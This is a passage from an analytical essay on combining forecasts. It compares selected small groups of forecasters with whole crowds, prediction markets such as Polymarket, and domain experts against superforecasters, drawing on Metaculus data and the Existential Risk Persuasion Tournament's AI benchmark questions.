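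Crowds may also have changed since the main Metaculus studies, because many forecasters now consult AI models. The Metaculus summary mentions an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant improved forecasting accuracy by 24 to 28%. If everyone consults similar models, individual forecasts could improve while their errors become more alike, so each extra person would improve the crowd's forecast less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* describes AI assistance as a new kind of social influence, because many people privately consult a single source that is always available.

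## Small selected groups against the whole crowd

If most people in a crowd add little to its forecast, an organiser might do better to find the few good forecasters and ignore the rest. Studies that draw random groups can't test this, because a random group is on average no more skilled than the crowd it comes from. To test it, researchers have to choose a group by its members' past accuracy and then score it on questions that weren't used to choose it.

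### What selection gains and what it costs

A selected group has more accurate members, but fewer of them to cancel each other's errors. Suppose an organiser can average fifty forecasters or pick five of them. The formula for correlated errors shows how much more accurate the five must be as individuals for the small group to match the large one:

| Error correlation ρ | Squared error of 50 | Squared error of a random 5 | Reduction in individual squared error that the five need |
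|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.118 | 0.280 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.600 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 0.804 | 0.840 | 4% |

The errors are shares of one typical forecaster's squared error, and the last column assumes the five forecasters' errors are as correlated as the fifty's. Dropping 45 people raises the error only slightly when everyone makes much the same mistakes, as economists do when they forecast growth. But people who make nearly the same mistakes probably also differ little in skill, so it may be hard to find five who are even 4% better.

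Past scores are a noisy guide to skill. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about fifty economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey for the second half of 2005, but Sohn's forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th on growth and 32nd on inflation (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*). Short records on yes/no questions are also unreliable. If home teams win 60% of games, someone who always picks the home team has about a 37% chance of being right in five or fewer of ten games.

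A poor choice of forecaster matters less when you pick several people than when you pick one. Mannes and colleagues told 96 people about five imaginary forecasters of film audiences, whose average errors were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. When asked, 67 of the 96 expected the average of all five forecasts to miss by 30, as if it could do no better than the average forecaster. If these are typical misses and the forecasters' errors are unrelated, the average of all five would miss by about 15.

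The best forecaster alone would miss by 10, which beats any average of the five. If the organiser can identify the top two but not which of them is better, averaging the two gives a typical miss of 11. Picking one of them at random gives 16, slightly worse than averaging all five.

### Taking the top few from a panel

Mannes and colleagues tested this strategy on two kinds of data. One was 40 sets of laboratory estimates, such as distances, prices and temperatures, from nearly 1,400 people. The other was about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators by the economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, made six months ahead between 1969 and 2009. In each round, they ranked people by their earlier errors, averaged the top few and compared the result with the truth. The table gives the absolute error of each method as a share of the average member's error:

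| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of everybody | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Best person in the last round | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best person over all past rounds | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Small group, chosen on the last round | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Small group, chosen on all past rounds | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The figures for small groups are averages over every size from two to ten. Small groups clearly beat the single best person in both kinds of data but had a modest advantage over the whole panel. Among economists, groups chosen by members' performance in the last round had errors about 6% lower than the whole panel's mean. In the laboratory, groups chosen by performance in all past rounds did 8% better than the whole panel, just short of statistical significance, and groups chosen by performance in one round did no better than the whole panel.

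The number of people needed to beat the whole group also varied. Three economists were enough when chosen on their results in the last survey, but it took six when they were chosen on their full record, and the laboratory groups needed seven. Mannes and colleagues found these numbers by trying every group size, whereas an organiser has to choose one beforehand.

Their 2014 paper extended the analysis to 90 data sets and simulations, and concluded that groups of five knowledgeable judges are accurate across a wide range of settings. Olsson and Loveday (2015), in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, report that groups of about five to thirteen did best in that paper, which led to the rule of thumb "take the top five". According to Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll intends the strategy for cases with perhaps 30 to 100 people to choose from.

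People don't use such records especially well. In another experiment by Mannes and colleagues, 80 students repeatedly chose among eleven economists who had forecast an interest rate over 24 half-years. Students who could pick either one economist or the average of all eleven picked one economist 80% of the time. Other students could also average any subset, and they usually did, but most often chose a pair. Always following the two economists who had just done best gave an average error of 0.51 percentage points, compared with 0.47 for the top three, 0.46 for the top six and 0.48 for all eleven. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by always averaging all eleven.

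Olsson and Loveday tried ten ways of choosing groups from the US and euro-zone surveys of professional forecasters, on growth, inflation and unemployment from 1999 to 2013. Groups chosen on forecasters' whole records were about as accurate as the full panel, with a squared error 1.01 times as large. Groups chosen on the last quarter or the last four quarters did better, with errors 0.84 times the full panel's. The most accurate method, at 0.74, started with the whole panel and repeatedly removed the person whose departure most improved the group's average forecast in the previous quarter. It stopped when no removal helped, leaving about ten people on average.

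That method probably did best because it judged people by how their errors combined with everyone else's. Ranking people by their own errors can fill a group with people who make similar errors. Olsson and Loveday chose a single quarter of training data after seeing that it worked best, and their 30 comparisons reuse the same two surveys, so 26% probably overstates what an organiser would gain.

In all these panels, the same people forecast the same quantity every quarter, so last year's inflation forecasts give some indication of who will forecast inflation well this year. Most technical questions, such as what the FrontierMath score will be in 2031, have no such history. Even with a history, no one can guarantee that a weighted average will beat the simple one, as *A hypothesis test algorithm for determining when weighting individual judgments reliably improves* (2024) points out.

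### Judging people by what they add

Someone who copies the crowd's forecast can have an excellent record without helping the crowd at all. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore measured the difference that each person made. They scored the crowd's mean forecast on a question, scored it again with one person left out, and averaged the difference over all the questions that person had answered:

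$$C_j = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i}\left(S_i - S_i^{-j}\right).$$

Here $S_i$ is the crowd's score on question $i$, $S_i^{-j}$ is its score without person $j$, and $N_j$ is the number of questions that person answered. Higher scores are better, so a positive $C_j$ means the person improved the crowd's score. Budescu and Chen dropped everyone whose contribution wasn't positive and weighted the others in proportion to their contributions.

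The first data came from the website Forecasting ACE, where 1,233 volunteers forecast 104 yes/no questions on current events. The analysis covered the 420 volunteers who had answered at least ten questions. Scores ran from 0 to 100, and a forecaster who answered 50% on every question would score 75.

| How Budescu and Chen combined the forecasts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Equal weights for all 420 people | 83.7 |
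| Equal weights for positive contributors (about 220 people) | 86.5 |
| Contribution weights | 88.3 |
| Weights from past scores, all 420 people | 77.4 |
| Weights from past scores, top 220 people | 80.1 |

Contribution weights closed 28% of the gap between the equal-weight forecast and a perfect score. When Budescu and Chen repeated the analysis with a logarithmic score, the weights closed only 7% of the gap, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the scoring rule.

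Weighting by past scores did worse than not weighting. Budescu and Chen think this is because forecasters' scores rise and fall together. Nearly everyone scores well on an easy question and badly on a surprising one, so raw scores don't separate people much, but a contribution is large only for someone who was right when the others were wrong. Another, simpler reason may be that the volunteers picked their own questions, so someone who answered only easy ones would have a record that overstated their skill.

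The weights for each of the 104 questions drew on all the other questions, including later ones, which an organiser could not do in practice. Budescu and Chen then ran a fairer test on 90 new questions, updating the weights each time one closed. The weighted forecast scored 87.9 against 83.6 for the simple mean, and it did better on 71 of the 90 questions. It did worse on the 16 economic questions (78.6 against 83.7), though that is a small sample, with only about ten positive contributors per question.

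Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the method to a multiyear geopolitical tournament. Budescu and Chen's second study is closer to questions that need specialist knowledge, because it used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters from 1999 to 2011. Each quarter, about 47 economists spread their probability over ranges of inflation and growth. An even spread would have scored 57.1. On inflation, the simple mean scored 57.9, the contribution-weighted average scored 61.0, and the equally weighted average of the six best contributors scored 62.6. Groups of fewer than three did worse than the whole panel. The choice of six again comes from trying every group size afterwards.

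On growth, the simple mean scored 53.4 and contribution weights 54.5, both worse than the even spread. Selecting the best members of a panel can't help much if none of them knows what will happen. Skill at forecasting one quantity also didn't carry over reliably to the other. Only 27% of the economists contributed positively on both inflation and growth, and 41% did so on one but not the other. If professional economists' skill differs this much between two closely related figures, a good record on elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI benchmarks.

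Bosse, who used random groups to show how crowd size affects Metaculus forecasts, also did the leave-one-out calculation for the site's users. More than 90% of individual contributions changed the Community Prediction's Brier score by less than 2%. But even with over a hundred forecasters, one person could occasionally improve or worsen the score by 5 to 10%.

People with better Brier scores tended to contribute more, but Bosse found many exceptions in both directions. Among users who did no better than always saying 50%, about as many helped the crowd as harmed it. If the crowd says 97%, a forecaster says 90%, and the event happens, the forecaster gets a good score but makes the crowd's forecast slightly worse.

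A small example shows how a less accurate person can be worth more. Nine people say 30% on each of two questions. The first resolves Yes and the second No, so their average Brier score is 0.290 (lower is better). A tenth person can join in one of two ways:

| Tenth person | Forecasts | Own Brier score | Crowd's new Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 30%, 30% | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| Dissenter | 90%, 80% | 0.325 | 0.266 |

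The dissenter has the worse record but improves the crowd, because they are wrong on a different question. The condition for when a newcomer harms an average leads to the same conclusion. Ranking by Brier score would favor the copier instead.

Bosse also found that the average contribution improved the crowd forecast, although the average user made it slightly worse. Both can be true if frequent forecasters make most of the helpful contributions, and users who forecast on at least a hundred questions did improve the crowd forecast on average. Forecasts more confident than the crowd's tended to help, which is consistent with the evidence for extremizing. Bosse calls the data noisy and ran no statistical tests, so these patterns still need checking. The method also doesn't identify useful forecasters in advance.

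### The best of Metaculus against everyone else

In a separate study, Bosse tested selected groups directly on yes/no questions. For each question, he ranked the forecasters by the reputation score Metaculus had given them before it opened. He then calculated the Community Prediction separately for the top-ranked 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 people, for everybody else, and for the whole crowd.

The five best forecasters never beat the rest on average. On questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, the top 10 to 20 sometimes did, and the top 20 or more did so reliably. On questions with more than 200, the rest always won on average. The whole crowd always beat the rest, so including the top forecasters improved its forecast, and it nearly always beat the top forecasters alone.

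Removing the 5 to 30 people with the worst reputations also made the forecast slightly worse. This seems to conflict with the tournament of Benjamin and colleagues, where dropping the weakest forecasters helped. Metaculus gives newcomers a reputation slightly below zero, so Bosse suspects he may have removed new people instead of bad ones. The Metaculus Prediction, which excludes nobody, did best in most comparisons.

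As with Bosse's random groups, timing may explain much of the small groups' weakness, because he scored forecasts over the whole life of a question and nobody paid these top users or asked them to keep their forecasts current. He notes that ten excellent people who meet for one afternoon might beat a crowd of 200 that day, but the crowd would have the advantage over two years because some of its members are always updating. One reader thought this could account for the entire effect. Another pointed out that the practical choice is often between five very good people at $200 an hour and 200 strangers who will forecast for almost nothing, and had never seen good data on that trade-off.

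For specialist questions, the larger problem is that Bosse chose the best forecasters by their Metaculus reputation, which combines all subjects, so the "best" on a question about AI benchmarks could be people who earned their standing on elections and epidemics. Reputation also reflects how much someone takes part, and it may reward copying. The study therefore tested accomplished generalists who took part occasionally, and it can't show how five people who know the subject would do.

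### Letting money set the weights

Prediction markets don't need an organiser to choose forecasters. Bigger bets count for more, and traders who are often wrong run out of money. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) finds that markets and forecasting polls are equally good at identifying elite forecasters, and that small elite crowds do well in either system.

A simple model shows how the weighting works. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and now costs $\pi$. Trader $i$ has money $m_i$, believes the chance is $p_i$, and bets so as to make their money grow fastest in the long run. Such a trader buys

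$$\frac{m_i(p_i - \pi)}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

contracts, or sells if the number is negative. Every purchase needs a seller, so these numbers must add up to zero across all traders, which gives

$$\pi = \frac{\sum_i m_i p_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

The market price is the average belief weighted by money. Suppose 990 outsiders with $100 each put the chance of a model release at 30%, and ten well-informed people put it at 90%. If the ten also have $100 each, the price is 31%, about the same as the average in a poll. If they have $20,000 each, the price is 70%.

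If the release happens, each trader's money is multiplied by $p_i/\pi$. The ten gain 28% and the outsiders lose 57%, so the ten would have more influence on the next question. This selects traders by their record, but it takes many resolved questions to work. On a single question about 2031, the weights reflect how much money each trader started with.

Real elections give some support to the idea that a few serious traders can set a price. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, found that 86% of traders in Kalshi's 2024 election markets were men and half were under 30, unlike the electorate. Yet the traders' political preferences didn't bias the prices. Accounts that made only one trade were the most biased, with 73% of their volume on Kamala Harris. On PredictIt in 2016, where each trader was limited to $850 per contract, people's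 bets followed their party more closely. A low limit makes a market more like a poll, and it would restrict insiders as much as partisans.

The effect of real money is less clear. *Crowds Believe in You* cites research in which play-money markets forecast sports about as well as real-money markets, though real money improved accuracy on other events.

### The skilled 3% on Polymarket

The largest test of who makes prices accurate is *Prediction Market Accuracy*, an April 2026 working paper by Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung. It covers every trade on Polymarket, the largest prediction market, from 2023 to 2025, a total of $13.76 billion in volume from 1.72 million accounts across about 210,000 markets.

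Profit alone doesn't show skill, because with so many accounts some will do very well by luck. The researchers compared each account's actual trades with what it would have earned had it chosen at random whether to buy or sell each time. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes the results of this test, called sign randomization:

| Group | Test result | Share of accounts |
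|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | Beat at least 95% of the random versions | 3.14% (54,477 accounts) |
| Lucky winners | Made money, but not significantly more than chance | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers | Lost money, but not significantly more than chance | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers | Did worse than at least 95% of the random versions | 6.4% |

A 3% pass rate doesn't by itself prove that skill exists. If every account traded at random, a test with a 5% threshold could pass up to 5% of them, or about 86,000 accounts. Fewer passed, partly because people who make only a few trades can't reach the threshold. If each bet is treated as a coin flip, someone who wins all four of their bets has a one-in-sixteen chance of doing so by luck, or about 6%, which is above the threshold.

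The traders' later results are better evidence. LeCompte (2026), in *Wisdom of a Few?*, reports that 44% of the traders classed as skilled passed the test again in data not used to select them. If they had only been lucky, no more than about 5% should have passed again. Even if every truly skilled trader passed the second time, at least 41% of the original group must have been skilled. The true share could be higher, since a skilled trader can have a bad period or stop trading.

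This small group, roughly 3% of traders, also accounted for most price discovery, the process by which new information gets into the price, and tended to react first, according to The Jerusalem Post. City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, an article by one of the researchers, concludes that the accuracy comes from an informed minority instead of the crowd. It also mentions the researchers' separate finding that markets were right about 78% of company earnings announcements a day beforehand, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts.

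That conclusion needs qualification because the skilled 3% of accounts number 54,477, which would be an enormous crowd on any forecasting site. Their expertise also varies. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* points out that they could include a sports bettor who follows injury news, a weather modeller, a cryptocurrency analyst, and an arbitrageur who profits from price differences between sites. Few of these people would know anything useful about FrontierMath. Forecasting an AI question would require the much smaller number who are skilled at AI, and the study's headline figure doesn't show how many there are.

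Unlike a poll's uninformed members, the 97% also give informed traders a chance to profit. Skilled traders and market makers (accounts that constantly offer both to buy and to sell) made more than 30% of the gains, lucky winners made the rest, and the losing accounts paid for all of it. If only informed people traded, and they all knew the same things, none of them would have anyone to profit from. *Crowds Believe in You* cites a study in which traders who tried to push prices away from the truth made them more accurate, because the mistakes attracted informed people who could profit from correcting them. So although a few people account for most of the price movement, removing everyone else might leave those few with no reason to trade, though nobody has tested this on Polymarket.

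How long the skill lasts is disputed. Other researchers analysed 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1% of users took 76.5% of the profits. That share is much larger than the skilled group's because ranking users by profit afterwards includes the luckiest. They also found that monthly performance persisted only weakly, and that even this could be due to which accounts were in the sample. Successful traders mostly posted offers and waited for others to accept them, so some of their profit may be payment for waiting rather than the result of special knowledge of the events.

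### When only insiders know

The Polymarket test can't distinguish a skilled analyst from someone with secret information, because both make money by betting in the right direction. The difference matters little for the accuracy of one price, but it matters for the next question. An analyst's skill carries over, while an employee who knows one company's release date has no such advantage in predicting another company's.

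The test may not count an insider as skilled, because someone who knows a single fact and places one large bet looks the same in it as a lucky gambler. The researchers looked at suspected insiders separately, and the reporter Olivia Stephanie, in *Polymarket’s “smart money” is just 3% of users, study finds*, says that these accounts moved prices faster than others but only around isolated events. The other analysis of Polymarket suggests that insider trading is unlikely to explain the profits of the biggest winners. Together these findings suggest that insiders have a large effect in a few markets and almost none in most.

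For a question such as when a company will release its next model, a market has an advantage over every kind of poll. An employee who knows the date is one forecaster among a thousand on a forecasting site and earns nothing for sharing it. On a market, the same person can make money by moving the price, and outsiders can learn from the movement without knowing who caused it. But this works only if the employee is willing to break the employer's rules, and perhaps the law, and if enough other people are betting to make it worthwhile. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that the number of science markets opened on Polymarket grew by about 5,700% during 2025. Informed traders are unlikely to have spread across so many.

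A market can't benefit from traders who already know the answer when that answer doesn't exist yet. No employee of an AI company knows what an AI model will score on FrontierMath in 2031. Some have better evidence than outsiders, but they can't be sure of a profit and would have to leave their money in the market for years. The economists who forecast European growth were in a similar position, and even a forecast from the best of them was worse than assigning equal probability to every outcome.

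## Experts against generalists in head-to-head tests

Nobody has a track record on what AI will be able to do in 2031, so an organiser has to choose forecasters on other grounds, most obviously professional knowledge of AI or a strong forecasting record on other subjects. Many people think the forecasting record matters more, because they have heard that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified information.

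*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, reviewed every relevant study they could find. They were 99% confident that good forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. They were much less sure that good forecasters beat experts, because few studies had compared the two and most of those were weak. In some, the experts had aims besides accuracy, and in others there were too few experts to produce a good combined forecast.

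Leech found that the main experiment in Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* compared specialists with PhDs to other people with PhDs who were forecasting outside their own area, whom the book calls "dilettantes". Undergraduates did far worse than the experts. Many people misremember the book as showing that informed amateurs predict politics as well as specialists do.

### The 30% claim

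In November 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the top forecasters in the ACE tournament had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts with access to secret data. The only data Leech and Yagudin could find behind this claim came from an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, the programme's manager at IARPA, and colleagues. It compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market where analysts traded on the same questions. Over 139 questions, the project's best method had an average Brier score of about 0.15, an error 34.7% lower than the analysts' market, which scored about 0.23.

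Those winning forecasts came from All Surveys Logit, a method that combined the forecasts of thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and certain psychological profiles, then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Goldstein's team chose it from about twenty methods after seeing the scores, although several others came within 2% of it.

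The analysts' forecasts were not adjusted this way, because they came from a market, and a market only reports its price. That market also seems to have had little trading. The Good Judgment Project ran a prediction market too, and its forecasters did about as well on it as the analysts did on theirs. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an Institute for Progress article by Leech and Yagudin, estimates the amateurs' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. The plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. So the amateurs look much better than the analysts, slightly better, or worse, depending on the method used to combine their forecasts.

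The scoring may also have helped the amateurs. Goldstein's measure averaged the Brier score over the days a question was open, which rewards people for exaggerating the chance of an event that would close the question early. Suppose a question lasts at most two days, and the event has a 20% chance of happening on each day. The honest forecast on the first day is 40%. But if the event happens that day, the first forecast makes up the whole score; otherwise it makes up half. The first-day forecast with the best expected score is therefore 50%. The project rewarded its survey forecasters under this rule, but both markets used a different one.

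It is also unclear whether the analysts were experts on what they were forecasting. ACE questions covered a wide range of subjects, and the analysts chose which ones to trade on. Christian Ruhl, a co-author of a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, pointed out in reply to the review that a specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the ruble.

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has defended a narrower version of the claim. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, accept that no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts. They note that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so the 30% can't have come from the finished study. But they add that in the following year a market of superforecasters was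 about as accurate as All Surveys Logit. If both results hold, a superforecaster market would have beaten the analysts' market by roughly a third, though that compares markets rather than individuals.

That argument combines results from different years and different questions. It also compares people selected for accuracy with analysts who were not. A market restricted to the top 2% of analysts might also have done much better. The ACE evidence therefore supports careful selection and combination of forecasts more than it supports generalists.

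Secret information sometimes gives forecasters a clear advantage. According to Leech and Yagudin's article, US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high", while Metaculus users didn't put it above 50% until mid-February 2022. This is a single event, but it fits the earlier model of a few informed people and a large crowd with only public information.

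### Diseases, nuclear weapons and borders

Only one study in the review compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and it was about infectious disease. The forecasting company Hypermind used 217 questions to compare experts, experienced forecasters, and people who were both. The experienced forecasters did 3% better than the experts, and experts with forecasting experience did best.

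If both groups had Brier scores of about 0.15, a 3% difference would be less than 0.005. If luck alone typically put one group or the other ahead by 0.05 on a question, it would produce an average gap of about 0.003 over 217 questions, so the result shows little more than that the groups were close. The experts had also volunteered to forecast, so they may have been better at it than their colleagues. Leech and Yagudin think this could make the forecasters' advantage look smaller than it is.

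During the COVID-19 pandemic, Metaculus users beat a panel of experts at predicting US cases and deaths. Leech and Yagudin cite this result in the forecasters' favour, but warn that such studies often fail to control for crowd size or for how often each side updated its forecasts. Metaculus records show that both can matter a great deal.

Expertise seems to help on some subjects and not on others, even within one field. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) took forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 and scored them over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The generalists were probably not superforecasters. According to the paper, *Long range subjective probability*, the original project asked specialists about events inside and outside their own fields.

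One explanation is that specialists can spend years following the causes of a nuclear programme, such as reactors, enrichment plants and a government's relations with its neighbours. Borders usually stay where they are and then change suddenly, so it is hard to improve on a forecast of "no change". The abstract doesn't report a test of this explanation. If it is right, AI benchmark scores may be more like nuclear programmes, because specialists can study what drives them, while a surprise decision to release a model may be more like a border change.

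### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most useful comparison that includes AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, along with nearer events that might be early signs of those threats. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

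The superforecasters and experts first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online with people of their own type. Next, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate and individual forecasting. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

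*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about the long run, most of all about AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the scores. They cover bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI, and the differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores varied:

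| Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most accurate group of participants against the least accurate | 0.18 |
| Median participant against educated members of the public | 1.82 |
| Median forecast against individual participants | about 1 |

The 0.18 gap between groups was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst about 55% of the time. The typical member of the public scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. Participants with either field knowledge or a forecasting record did much better than people with neither, though the participants had also spent months on the task.

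Combining forecasts mattered over five times as much as the choice of group. A gain of one standard deviation moves an average participant to about the 84th percentile. Because forecasters' errors are correlated, most of that gain would probably have come from the first ten people, so the result doesn't show that the tournament needed all 169.

Individual participants still did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast did not beat the trend rule, but there is weak evidence that it did slightly better than the no-change rule. The institute says this is because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

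On questions like these, where little happened, a rule that always predicts nothing new looks excellent. A forecaster who gives a rare disaster a 3% chance scores slightly worse than the rule each time the disaster doesn't happen, and 38 questions are far too few to show whether 3% was sensible. The same mix of questions could also hide the value of expertise, if experts' knowledge helps mainly when a field is changing fast.

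### Four surprises about AI

AI was changing fast, and there the groups came apart. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that each group had put on what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.83 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% | 1.24 |
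| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.77 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 1.32 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 1.04 |

On the Olympiad question, the experts gave the actual outcome a probability of 8.6%, 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%. The two groups' log scores were −2.45 and −3.77, and the gap of about 1.3 is the natural log of that ratio. The groups look more alike on the Brier score, at 0.84 and 0.95.

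If AI had not won gold by then, the superforecasters would have had the better log score by only 0.07, much less than the experts' actual lead. The experts' forecast therefore had the better expected score as long as the true chance of a gold medal was above about 5%. Hardly anyone would now argue that the chance was lower than that, but one event can't show whether it was 6% or 60%.

The percentages for the three benchmarks are presumably the chances each group gave to AI doing at least as well as it did. On this measure, the group that expects more progress always looks better, even when its forecast is less accurate. If one forecaster expects a score of 50, another expects 60, and the score turns out to be 50, the second gave a higher chance to "at least 50" despite being further off. On these benchmarks, though, every percentage is below 50%, which means the results were above both groups'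 medians. The experts' forecasts were therefore probably closer as well as higher.

The results suggest that experts are better than superforecasters at forecasting AI, and the evidence would be strong if the four questions were independent tests. Multiplying the four ratios would then show that the experts gave the combined outcome 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Someone who started with even odds on which group understood AI progress better would end up about 98% sure that it was the experts.

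But the questions were not independent, because language models improved faster than nearly everyone expected, which raised several scores at once. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), by the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, reports that in June 2023 GPT-4 held the record on MMLU and a version of GPT-4 with extra training held the record on MATH. If all four surprises count as one test, the ratio is about 2.8, the typical ratio on one question, and the same person would be 74% sure instead of 98%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, since a model can improve at exams without winning an Olympiad medal.

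Both groups were also wrong in the same direction, so they shared much of their error. The experts' average log score on the four questions was −1.55, closer to the superforecasters' −2.60 than to a perfect score of 0.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Producing hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

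On all six questions, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did. They were right about AI and wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts may have understood their field better, or experts in general may expect too much of the technology they work on, in which case the AI experts were lucky that theirs took off. An AI question on which progress was disappointing would help to tell these explanations apart, because experts with real knowledge should have seen some of the disappointment coming. None of the four AI questions had that outcome.

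Small samples are another weakness. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, which uses some of the tournament's AI forecasts, reports that only five to seven domain experts answered those questions, compared with 14 to 19 experts of all kinds. The median of five forecasts can change a lot if one forecaster drops out.

Pooling all the forecasts would also give so few specialists little influence. If seven AI experts averaged 8.6% on the Olympiad question and 80 superforecasters averaged 2.3%, the mean of all 87 forecasts would be 2.8%. Weighting the two groups equally would give 5.5%.

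### A second look at the same benchmarks

Steinhardt's article also compares forecasts for MATH and MMLU. In the summer of 2022, Steinhardt, the Metaculus crowd and Hypermind's forecasters each predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach by 30 June 2023. The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's predicted ranges, so both forecasts were good. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did worst because the MMLU result was far outside their range.

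The XPT participants had forecast results for 2024 but not 2023, so Steinhardt compared their forecasts with Metaculus's August 2023 forecasts for 2024, which drew on an extra year of information. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU result would, though each should happen only 5% of the time. The chances of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentile were 15% and 30%. Steinhardt ranked the experts above the superforecasters, and the scores that came in later put them in the same order.

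Metaculus shouldn't get much credit here, because Steinhardt used its forecast as the stand-in for the truth when judging the XPT groups. But its good result on the 2023 scores didn't depend on that. Its forecasters chose for themselves whether to forecast AI. They weren't selected as AI experts or superforecasters, though some may have been either. An open crowd whose members care about a subject may know more about it than a panel of excellent generalists who have to answer every question.

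The superforecasters' first forecasts suggest they were missing a recent result. In June 2022, Google researchers published Minerva, a language model that raised the record on MATH from 7% to 50%. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55%. They had either not seen the result or not had time to use it, and Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better at this stage because they had heard about it. The superforecasters' forecasts were much higher in the final stage. This part of the experts' advantage was public information that a diligent generalist could have found in an afternoon.

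In a comment on Steinhardt's article, a participant in both the XPT and the Hypermind contest wrote that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did and had a duty to keep it secret. Theirs would probably have been the most valuable forecast on that question. Others in the discussion disagreed about whether people with such knowledge should take part. A test of experts that excludes those who already know the answer measures general knowledge of the field, not private information.

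### Reasons to trust one group more

The first argument for generalists is calibration. Superforecasters have had years of practice and feedback at turning a vague belief into a number, while most experts have never had a forecast scored. Steinhardt, for example, had almost the same median forecast for MATH in 2024 as the XPT's AI experts (80.7% against 80%) but a higher 95th percentile (97.5% against 95%). Steinhardt attributes the wider range to practice and thinks that novices underestimate how wide such a range must be. But although the superforecasters also had practice, their ranges on these two benchmarks were even worse than the experts'.

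A better argument for generalists is that they give weight to reference classes, or sets of similar past cases. New technologies often arrive later and cost more than their developers hope, and the superforecasters' estimates for hydrogen and carbon capture, though too optimistic, were closer than the experts'. But the same habit would have led them to expect ordinary progress in AI. A reference class helps only if it contains the right cases, and choosing them for a new technology may require knowledge of the field.

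Practical considerations can also favour generalists. Leech and Yagudin note that forecasters have public scores, so an organiser can find the best ones, whereas nobody can easily tell which of a hundred professors is the best forecaster. The choice is then often between an excellent generalist and an average expert. Experts may also have reasons to hide what they think. For example, a department that funds research may want its funding decisions to look good. *Cause exploration prizes training experts to be forecasters* argues that a good forecaster can learn much of what a question requires quite quickly, though few have time to do this for many subjects.

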